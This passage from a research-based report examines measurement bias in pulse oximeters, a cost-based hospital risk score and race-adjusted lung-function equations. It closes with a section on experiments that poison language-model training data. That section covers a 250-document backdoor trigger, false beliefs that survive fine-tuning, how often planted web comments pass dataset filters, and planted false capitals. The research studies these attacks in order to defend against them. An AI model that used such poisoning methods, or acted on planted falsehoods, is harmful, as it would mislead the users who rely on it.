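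The choice of volunteers then determines how the error is split between people with light and dark skin. Suppose that at the same R, people with dark skin have a true saturation 3 points lower than people with light skin. A table built only from light-skinned volunteers will be right for them and 3 points too high for people with dark skin. If 15% of the volunteers have dark skin and the manufacturer fits one curve to everyone, readings will be 0.45 points too low on light skin and 2.55 too high on dark skin. With equal numbers, readings will be 1.5 points too low on light skin and 1.5 too high on dark skin. As with creatinine equations that leave out race, changing the mix of people shifts error from one group to the other but leaves the 3-point gap. Closing that gap requires a better light source or a device that also measures the skin.

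*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* puts the real gap in readings between Black and white patients with the same arterial saturation at up to 2.5 points. It attributes the gap to broad-spectrum light combined with the calibration procedures that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires.

### Warnings from 1987 onwards

In 1987, Cecil and colleagues found that oximeters were less accurate in patients with darker skin, according to the commentary *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*. In 1989, *Skin color and ear oximetry* reported that two devices worn on the ear failed to get a reading or showed a warning in 15% to 18% of cases with the darkest skin, compared with 1% of cases with lighter skin.

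*Update on the management of acute respiratory failure using non-invasive ventilation* describes a 1990 study in which Jubran and Tobin compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in 54 patients on ventilators, 29 of them Black and 25 white. A target reading of 92% ensured a safe arterial oxygen pressure in 91.7% of the white patients but only 50% of the Black patients. Jubran and Tobin suspected that manufacturers had calibrated their devices mostly on white people, and urged the manufacturers to collect data from Black patients. In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, Tobin and Jubran (2022) wrote that, 31 years later, they knew of no manufacturer that had tried to build in an adjustment. They also cite an experiment with black nail varnish as evidence that pigment was responsible, but the varnish made readings too low, so the experiment shows only that a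 dark layer can interfere.

Outsiders could not inspect the calibration tables because manufacturers treat their algorithms as trade secrets. The error was also easy to miss at ordinary saturations. Research cited in *Equity-Driven Sensing System for Measuring Skin Tone–Calibrated Peripheral Blood Oxygen Saturation (OptoBeat)* found errors of up to 8 points on darkly pigmented skin at low saturations, but no significant error above 80%.

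The accuracy standard could hide the problem as well. Regulators judge an oximeter by its root-mean-square error: the square root of the average of (SpO₂ − SaO₂)² over all the volunteers together. The limit for a finger clip is about 3. Take the device calibrated with 15% dark-skinned volunteers, test it on a similar group, and let readings scatter around each group's average error with a standard deviation of 2. The result is:

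√(4 + 0.15 × 2.55² + 0.85 × 0.45²) ≈ 2.3

The device passes comfortably, even though it reads 2.55 points too high on dark skin.

FDA guidance from 2013 recommended testing oximeters on at least two darkly pigmented volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more. Manufacturers were free to ignore this, and many seem to have done so. Sleep Review reports on a study of FDA clearance summaries, led by researchers at Johns Hopkins, which found that only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. These figures are a rough guide to what manufacturers did, because a company might test on people with dark skin and leave that out of the summary.

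### Oximeter readings paired with arterial blood

During the pandemic, hospitals used oximeters to triage patients, adjust oxygen and monitor people at home, according to *Racial bias in pulse oximetry measurement*, a summary from AHRQ, a US government health research agency. In 2020, a short letter by Sjoding and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* renewed attention to the old warnings.

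The researchers searched hospital data for oximeter readings and arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of each other. They found 10,789 pairs from 1,333 white and 276 Black patients who were receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020. Another 37,308 pairs came from 7,342 white and 1,050 Black patients in intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The researchers counted cases of *hidden hypoxaemia*, in which arterial saturation was below 88% although the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. The table gives these cases as a share of all pairs with an oximeter reading in that range.

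| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed them.

These percentages depend on how common low oxygen was in each group as well as on the device. If the Black patients were sicker, more of their reassuring readings would be wrong even with an oximeter that worked equally well on everyone. Another result in the letter largely avoids this problem. For a random pair of Michigan blood samples from patients of the same race, one with oxygen saturation below 88% and one without, the oximeter ranked the two correctly about 89% of the time for white patients and 84% for Black patients. Adding the same error to every Black patient's reading would not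 change the ranking, so their readings must also have been more scattered, and subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them.

*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that pulse oximeters had a larger average error and more scatter in Black patients than in white patients on general wards of US veterans' hospitals. Even when a recent blood test had agreed with the oximeter, a later normal reading was less reliable for Black patients.

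Some oximeters may be much better than others. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that Sjoding and colleagues, like most later researchers, pooled readings from several manufacturers' devices. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* covers more than 10,000 readings from one device. The only statistically significant difference between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations of 70% to 80%. Researchers normally study such low levels in healthy volunteers, who have better circulation than patients in intensive care. FDA advisers concluded in 2022 that other factors, including poor circulation, explained some of the disparity.

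The research is uneven. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, rated 28 of 44 studies at high risk of bias. Hospital studies also tend to use race as a stand-in for skin colour, which can mislead. In a study of COVID-19 patients by Crooks and colleagues, oximeters overestimated arterial saturations of 85% to 89% by an average of 5.8 points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in white patients, an order that pigment alone is unlikely to explain.

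### Delayed treatment

An error of a few points matters most when doctors act on a threshold. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* cites research that links the overestimates to less supplemental oxygen and to delays in diagnosing and treating COVID-19. AHRQ mentions a study in the Johns Hopkins Health System that found more inaccurate readings among Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, which could lead to missed or late diagnoses.

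The harm caused by these misreadings is harder to prove than the misreadings themselves. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about how the clinical effects differ by race. Most of the studies measured how often each racial group had hidden hypoxaemia, then separately compared the outcomes of patients with and without it. Patients with it did worse, but they also had less oxygen in their blood, so the comparison cannot show how much of the harm came from the misleading reading. Some evidence suggests that Black patients with hidden hypoxaemia received poorer treatment than white patients with it.

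### The FDA's unfinished guidance

The FDA warned doctors and patients in February 2021 that skin pigmentation, among other things, could affect pulse oximeter readings. It then supported studies in adults and children and held two advisory meetings before issuing draft guidance on 7 January 2025.

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends that manufacturers test each device on at least 150 healthy volunteers and collect at least 3,000 paired readings. Staff would grade each volunteer's forehead on the ten-level Monk Skin Tone scale, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three bands. An instrument would also measure skin colour where the sensor sits. The overall root-mean-square error should be below 3%. The average error should differ between any two bands by less than 1.5 points at arterial saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70%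 to 85%. The hypothetical device with a 3-point gap would meet the limit on overall error but fail the limit on differences between bands.

Tests on healthy people reveal little about how oximeters perform on patients with both dark skin and poor circulation, and the draft leaves out oximeters sold for sport or general wellness. The draft is also only a recommendation. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Lipnick and colleagues welcomed it but warned that it could have unintended consequences unless it is refined further. The FDA expects some existing devices to pass without significant changes, and generally intends to review their new labels within 30 days.

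Nearly two years later, the guidance is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it has since moved up to the agency's second tier of priorities for fiscal 2027.

The FDA has already cleared a Philips sensor with a stated root-mean-square error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones, according to Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. That overall figure does not show how the error differs between groups. The FDA has also cleared a Medtronic processor designed to give more consistent readings.

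### An error that nobody wrote down

Wrong readings also distort any measure calculated from them. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, and doctors grade its severity by counting these events. One standard rule counts an event only if saturation drops by at least 4%. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that Azarbarzin and colleagues tested this rule in two groups of participants. The share of airflow events that met the rule was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. Scoring the same events by heart-rate response showed no comparable racial difference. In Black participants, the heart-rate score was also associated with cardiovascular events or death, but the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with them.

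A constant error would not change the size of a measured drop, so if the oximeter is responsible, its overestimate must grow as oxygen falls. Laboratory studies have found this pattern. If a device reads 1 point too high at 95% and 2 points too high at 90.5%, a true drop of 4.5 points appears as 3.5 and isn't counted.

Nobody in this chain wrote down a false belief, so a search of these records for a mistaken doctrine would find nothing. A nurse who records "SpO₂ 93%" copies the display correctly, and the technician who scores a sleep study follows the scoring rule.

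A model trained on the records can still learn the error. If a hospital trains a model to predict which patients' saturation will fall below 88%, and uses oximeter readings as the outcome, the model learns to predict the reading rather than the patient's true saturation. It may score well on records held back for testing, because they contain the same error, while it underestimates the danger to patients with dark skin. Comparing the notes with a medical guideline would not reveal this. Arterial blood tests could, because they measure saturation independently, but many patients never have one. This is an inference from how training works, though the sleep scores suggest that the same thing already happens in a much simpler calculation.

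A language model trained on clinical notes could learn the error too. Its training data may also include Sjoding and colleagues' letter, so it might give users the correct information that oximeters can read too high on dark skin. But that information isn't enough to identify which readings are wrong. Even if a note gave the patient's skin tone and the make of the device, the scatter in the readings would leave it uncertain whether a particular 93% was really 88%.

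## Health costs and lung function: two more audits

An *audit* compares an algorithm's output with an independent measurement, group by group. Sjoding and colleagues audited pulse oximeters by comparing their readings with arterial blood tests. Auditing a hospital risk score or a lung function equation is harder, because no single test measures how ill a person is or how much air healthy lungs should hold.

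### A risk score that predicted spending

American health systems run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools.

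The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

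The developers chose the patient's total medical spending in the following year as the algorithm's *label*, the quantity it learns to predict. Spending was a reasonable choice because insurers record it precisely and sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, even though everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty reaching a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of a medical system that had mistreated Black people.

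Suppose spending averages $2,000 per illness for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five would then both have a forecast of $8,000. Both forecasts would be correct, so making the software more accurate would not remove the difference in illness between patients with the same forecast.

### Testing the score against illness

The researchers tested for *calibration*, which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. If R is the score and Y the outcome:

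E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The score roughly passed when Y was spending. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147, and white patients $4,995. But the score failed when Y was the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8.

A count of diagnoses depends partly on access to care, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. That would make the true gap larger. Physical measurements also showed a gap. Among patients with the same score, systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher in Black patients, and HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

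To show how the gap affected places on the programme, the researchers simulated a series of swaps. They compared a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, gave the place to the Black patient if he had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

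The second figure doesn't show what a repaired algorithm would achieve, though people often quote it that way. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance, and it replaced white patients with Black ones but never the reverse. A better guide is an experiment in which the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data. None used race, and they differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

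| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group, but the algorithm then found fewer of the most expensive patients. A health system that runs the programme mainly to save money might prefer the option in the first row.

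Doctors could have corrected the scores but mostly did not. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

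The scores in the study date back to 2013, so the method had been in use for at least six years. Researchers had known for about two decades that Americans spent less on care for Black patients than for white patients with the same needs. The industry's checks could not reveal the problem because they also used cost as a stand-in for illness. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

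### How race entered lung function tests

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. Doctors look mainly at the forced vital capacity (FVC), which is the total, and at FEV1, the amount in the first second. They compare each with a *reference value*, the result expected from a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. For decades, the reference value also depended on race. By convention, a result is abnormal if it falls below the fifth percentile of the healthy group.

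In *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, an official American Thoracic Society statement, Bhakta, Bime and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1785 that enslaved people had deficient lungs. In the nineteenth century Samuel Cartwright, a proslavery plantation doctor, built a spirometer and put the deficiency at 20%. Benjamin Gould measured Union soldiers at the end of the Civil War but did not account for the hunger, overcrowding and infections that formerly enslaved men had endured. By 1896 the insurance statistician Frederick Hoffman was citing lung capacity as proof of racial inferiority. The Black scholar Kelly Miller replied that living conditions affected the lungs.

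The modern correction came from a 1974 study of asbestos workers in Louisiana. Rossiter and Weill found lower average readings in the Black workers and published a correction factor of 13.2%. They argued that Black and white workers lived and worked in similar conditions, so genetics was the likely explanation. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, note that the same study found no racial difference in the breathing capacity men needed for a standard level of exercise. This suggests that a given number of litres supports the same work in either group, which is a reason not to adjust disability assessments for race.

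Some officials adopted the correction to protect Black workers. In 1978 the US workplace safety regulator proposed a 15% adjustment so that employers would not turn away healthy Black applicants, although it acknowledged other data suggesting a difference of 8%. The American Medical Association (AMA) added a fixed adjustment to its guide for rating impairment in 1984. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international network of researchers, published separate equations for four racial or ethnic groups. Its data included 57,395 white people but only 3,545 African Americans.

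Bhakta and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 40-year-old man who is six feet tall and has an FEV1 of 3.50 litres. The African American equation predicts 3.84 litres, so his result is 91% of the predicted value, which is normal. The white equation predicts 4.50 litres, so his result is 78% of the predicted value and falls below the fifth percentile.

In 2022 the GLI researchers introduced GLI Global, a race-neutral equation that is a weighted average of the four groups. The American Thoracic Society recommended it in April 2023, with the support of 30 of the 33 participants in its workshop. By then the 1974 correction factor was 49 years old, and the belief behind it was more than two centuries old.

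### Evidence from outside the reference group

The spirometer, unlike the oximeter, measured everyone accurately. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* cites research in which Black people had 12% to 15% lower lung function than white people of the same age, sex and height. The dispute is over whether doctors should treat that difference as normal.

Researchers had chosen "healthy" volunteers by excluding smokers and people with known lung disease, but not people whose lungs grew less because of premature birth, polluted air or childhood infections. If such harm is more common among Black volunteers, the damage is included in the normal range that a race-specific equation gives for their race. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. It is uncertain how much of the gap this explains. A review that Bhakta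 and colleagues cite found estimates from 2% to 43% for the share of the FEV1 difference due to social and economic factors. Some researchers think body proportions matter too, but studies have found conflicting results.

The independent measurements therefore had to be symptoms, scans and survival. If an equation separates healthy lungs from diseased ones equally well in each group, people with the same percentage of their predicted value should fare about the same. With race-specific equations, Black patients fared worse at the same percentage, and a single equation narrowed the gap. The survival studies are weak evidence for this, as Bhakta and colleagues concede. Lung disease explains little of the difference in death rates between Black and white Americans, so lowering Black patients' results could make them match survival better by coincidence.

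Evidence from the lungs themselves is more persuasive. In one cohort, Black and white participants with the same percentage of predicted FEV1 had more similar rates of emphysema when researchers calculated that percentage with a race-neutral equation. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* reports that race-specific equations had no advantage in modelling breathlessness or features of CT scans in two groups of smokers. But race-neutral equations are not much better at prediction. Diao and colleagues compared the two approaches on symptoms, hospital admissions, new disease and death, and found that their ability to rank patients by risk differed by about one percentage point at most.

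### Who gains and who loses

Small differences in overall prediction can come with large changes in diagnosis, because many people's results lie close to a cut-off. Diao and colleagues projected the effects of GLI Global on the US population, as Madhusoodanan reports in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. The new equation could change the classification of breathing impairment for 12.5 million people. Findings of low lung volume without airway obstruction would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, a study of patients' test results, found a smaller rise, of nearly 40%, in the number of Black patients classed as having restricted lungs. Some people newly classed this way will get treatment they had been missing, while others will be tested for a disease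 they do not have.

Disability pay for Black veterans would rise by a projected $1.10 billion a year, or 17%, while pay for white veterans would fall by $0.52 billion, or about 1%. The Department of Veterans Affairs questioned the estimates and expects a smaller effect.

The issue had already come up in court in the 1990s, when lawyers for the manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers in Baltimore could not join a lawsuit over asbestos because they did not meet race-specific criteria for impairment. The lawyers relied on the medical societies' guidelines. The judge at first accepted race-based limits but reversed his position in March 1999, about 24 years before the American Thoracic Society changed its advice.

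In employment, the gains and losses are reversed. Diao and colleagues estimated that 754,000 Black adults could become ineligible for firefighting and 1.27 million white adults could become eligible, although most of these adults would never apply.

The effect on surgery is harder to judge. Before removing part of a lung to treat cancer, surgeons estimate the FEV1 that will remain. If it is below 30% of the predicted value, the patient needs an exercise test first. Bhakta and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man whose estimated remaining FEV1 would be 31% of the predicted value by the African American equation but 28% by an average one. A separate study found that surgeons were less likely to recommend surgery to Black patients when they saw race-neutral results, which could deny some patients a cure and spare others serious complications. For transplants, a lower percentage can help by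 triggering an earlier referral. On the 2020 US waiting list, GLI Global would have moved Black and Asian candidates up by an average of 21 places but shortened their expected wait by only about four days.

Adoption is incomplete. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* reports that its hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco have switched, but the medical societies cannot make others do so. The AMA panel agreed in July 2024 to remove race from its impairment guide, which most states use for workers' compensation. A year later, Khazanchi and colleagues wrote that the change was pending the guide's next update and that some federal programmes still required race-based equations. They want doctors and agencies to encourage patients disadvantaged by the old equations to seek new ratings, much as kidney patients recovered lost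 waiting time.

### The case for keeping race

Removing race can also make predictions worse for the patients the change is meant to protect. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) built four models from the records of 4,230 patients. Including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients and made the models fairer by several measures. If a model underestimates a patient's risk, doctors could monitor the patient too little after surgery.

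*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* offers one explanation of how this can happen without any biological difference. Among 77,836 adults, 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of colorectal cancer, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although the cancer was slightly more common among Black participants. Black participants were also more likely not to know their family history. A Black patient's report of no family history may therefore be weaker evidence of low risk than a white patient's, and a model can adjust for this only if race is one of its inputs.

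In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Dropping race from the model would lower the predicted risk of an average Black patient by about three points, though refitting it might recover some of that, since other predictors could absorb part of the difference. The American Heart Association left race out of its PREVENT equations because readers might take it as a sign of biological destiny, and included neighbourhood deprivation as an optional predictor. That objection is about how people would interpret race, and it may not convince a patient whose risk the model underestimates. Neighbourhood averages can also be wrong about individuals.

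Defenders of race-specific lung equations warn of overdiagnosis. According to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, applying the white equation to everyone could label almost 40% of African American adults as having reduced lung function, many of them without respiratory disease. The American Thoracic Society instead chose an average equation, which changes Black patients' results less. Its supporters also point to patient outcomes, and *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that adjusting for race does not improve prediction of clinical events or complications after surgery.

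These findings are compatible because the models predict different things. Khor and colleagues predicted whether a cancer came back, an event that matters to the patient. A lung equation predicts the average volume in a group that researchers have called healthy, and race can improve that prediction without helping anyone find disease. The hospital risk score already left race out, and adding it would hardly have changed the score, because the score was roughly calibrated for spending. The remedy was to train the software to predict a different label.

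### Choosing between errors

An audit can establish how accurate a method is in each group if the independent measurement is sound. It may also show that no method can equalise every kind of error. Loftus, Russell and colleagues explain this problem in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A calibrated score cannot give the groups equal error rates among both the sick and the healthy unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same rate of disease.

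Suppose a test sorts people in groups A and B into "high risk", of whom 80% are ill, and "low risk", of whom 10% are ill. The test is calibrated because these figures hold in both groups. If 20% of group A and 40% of group B are ill, the test must label 14% of A and 43% of B as high risk. It then misses 43% of the sick people in A but only 14% in B, and it wrongly flags 4% of the healthy people in A and 14% in B. An auditor can report all of these numbers, but someone else has to decide which should be equal.

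Someone must also decide where to put the cut-off. If p is the probability that a patient is ill, B the benefit of further tests to a sick patient and H their harm to a healthy one, testing is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)H, or:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, doctors should test anyone with a probability above 10%. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold rises to 50%. Lung function thresholds rarely come from this kind of calculation. Khazanchi and colleagues found no good evidence for the cut-offs used to rate partial disability, and in early studies a worker's exercise capacity could differ by as much as 150% from the estimate based on his FEV1. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) want the profession to re-examine decisions that depend on thresholds, because every reference equation has limits.

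Whether a low reading helps or harms someone also depends on the decision it is used for. The same reading can entitle a Black worker to compensation for damaged lungs and disqualify him from his next job. Bhakta and colleagues considered using different equations for different purposes, but many workshop participants feared that this would be too complicated and too easy to bias.

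## Experiments that plant false facts in training data

Researchers who plant a falsehood in training data know from the start that it is false, whereas doctors and researchers took decades to recognise the errors in kidney, oxygen and lung measurements. Experimenters can also count the false documents and train a second model on clean text for comparison. These experiments give the best available evidence on how much false text it takes to change a model's answers, although most use models far smaller than commercial ones and facts unrelated to medicine.

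### A trigger planted with 250 documents

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a short trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. They trained three models for each setting, 72 in all.

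The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. A hundred documents did not raise perplexity that much, but 250 raised it by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Success therefore depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the backdoor worked about as well as before.

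No clean document in the experiment contained the trigger, so nothing in the training data conflicted with the gibberish. The contamination fraction for what follows the trigger was 100%, however much clean text the researchers added. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 web pages could overturn any fact. If 25,000 documents state that insulin lowers blood sugar and 250 deny it, by contrast, the contamination fraction is about 1%, and a larger corpus would probably contain more correct statements.

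The researchers also did not test whether their trigger would survive post-training. In a related experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also thinks attackers find it harder to get documents into a training set than to write enough of them.

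### Beliefs that survive later training

Zhang and colleagues planted claims that true text could contradict. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they wrote themselves. Their false dialogues covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They wrote 50 questions about each comparison, used 40 in training and kept 10 for testing.

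The planted beliefs still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. When the researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model about Texas, it replied that the state covered 121,500 square miles, slightly less than California's 126,500. The figure for Texas is less than half the true area.

This was a large dose. If the researchers divided it equally among the comparisons, each received about a million tokens, more than twice the total in the 250-document experiment.

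Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text could reach a training set through public comment sections. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of such pages, they replaced the comments with planted text, then applied the extraction tools and filters behind an open training dataset. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

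0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters were not reacting much to the planted text, since only 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of the dataset. However, the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so if a typical page has 750 words, they would make up about 0.0065% of the training text. This estimate assumes that someone attempts to comment on every page in the crawl and that websites would not block the comments. The researchers did not test this by posting on live sites.

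Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In a test of this step, 65.3% of rewritten documents kept a planted claim, written in ordinary prose, that one product was better than another, but only 1.2% kept planted strings of random characters.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer Citroën to Renault, Boeing to Airbus or Pfizer to Moderna. Clean models chose each company about half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the preferred company's share of choices at three doses, measured as a fraction of all training tokens.

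| Model | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, after pretraining | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 |
| 65 million, after instruction tuning | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion, after pretraining | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| 1.3 billion, after instruction tuning | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The larger model learned more from a small amount of planted text, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect. These figures are for planted text written as labelled dialogues. When the researchers removed the labels, which makes the text harder to filter out, the 1.3-billion-parameter model retained no measurable preference after tuning.

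This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' results. Graf and colleagues used their entire dose on one pair of companies at a time, so they planted far more text for each belief, yet little of the belief survived. The two teams used different post-training data and methods, which may matter as much as the dose. A preference for one carmaker over another is also easy to plant, because no settled fact contradicts it.

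### Guess the Capital

These experiments tested models on the same comparisons the researchers had targeted. *Misinformation without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) examines what happens when a later decision depends on the planted fact.

Researchers gave eight existing models further training on short statements about capital cities. For some countries, the statements named a false capital, as in "The capital of France is Berlin". A control model received the same number of statements in the same positions, but with the true capital.

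Each model then played a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities. Each city has its own pattern of expected answers, and the program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's replies. Any two patterns differ on four questions, so one wrong reply cannot change the result. The program can pick the false capital over the true one only if the model's replies match the false capital's pattern on at least three of the four questions where the two differ, or on two if the tie-break favors it. The training text never mentioned the game, and the program's rule never changed, so any difference between a model and its control came from their replies.

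The table gives results for five of the models after 1,000 added statements per country, averaged over five runs. Each arrow points from the control's result to that of the model trained on false statements.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Picks false capital in the game | Picks true capital in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
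| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Models that nearly always preferred the false capital when asked directly rarely chose it in the game. Someone who tested only direct questions would greatly overestimate the effect on decisions.

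A direct test can also miss an effect. After training on 500 false statements per country, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But false training changed a correct pick to the false capital on 63 boards, and 26 of those boards were in the 15 cases. When Tian and Rizoiu compared two truthfully trained models, only about three boards changed this way. The likelihoods help explain why the test missed the effect. In the cases that passed, the control gave each token of the true capital, on average, about 100 million times the probability of a token of the false one. After false training the ratio was about 1.16, but a pass-or-fail test counts both results as correct.

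False training also caused mistakes that did not involve the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's replies fit the true capital and others fit the false one, a third city may match the mixture best.

The order in which a model writes the parts of its answer can also affect whether they are correct. When the researchers asked one model only for Chile's currency, it correctly gave the Chilean peso, but when they asked it to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Only four prompts, all for the same model, met the strict conditions for this test, so the test shows that the error can happen but not how often.

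Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5 9B on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. The model then preferred the false location on all 12 test items about it. It scored 69.3% on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, including anatomy and medicine. A control model trained on correct documents scored 69.6%. Both scores were about eight points below the original model's, so further training on either set of documents did some general damage. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen. Two of these are about its location, and the model trained on the false documents answered both correctly.

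### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu then studied a real rumour that combined a false number with a false story. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

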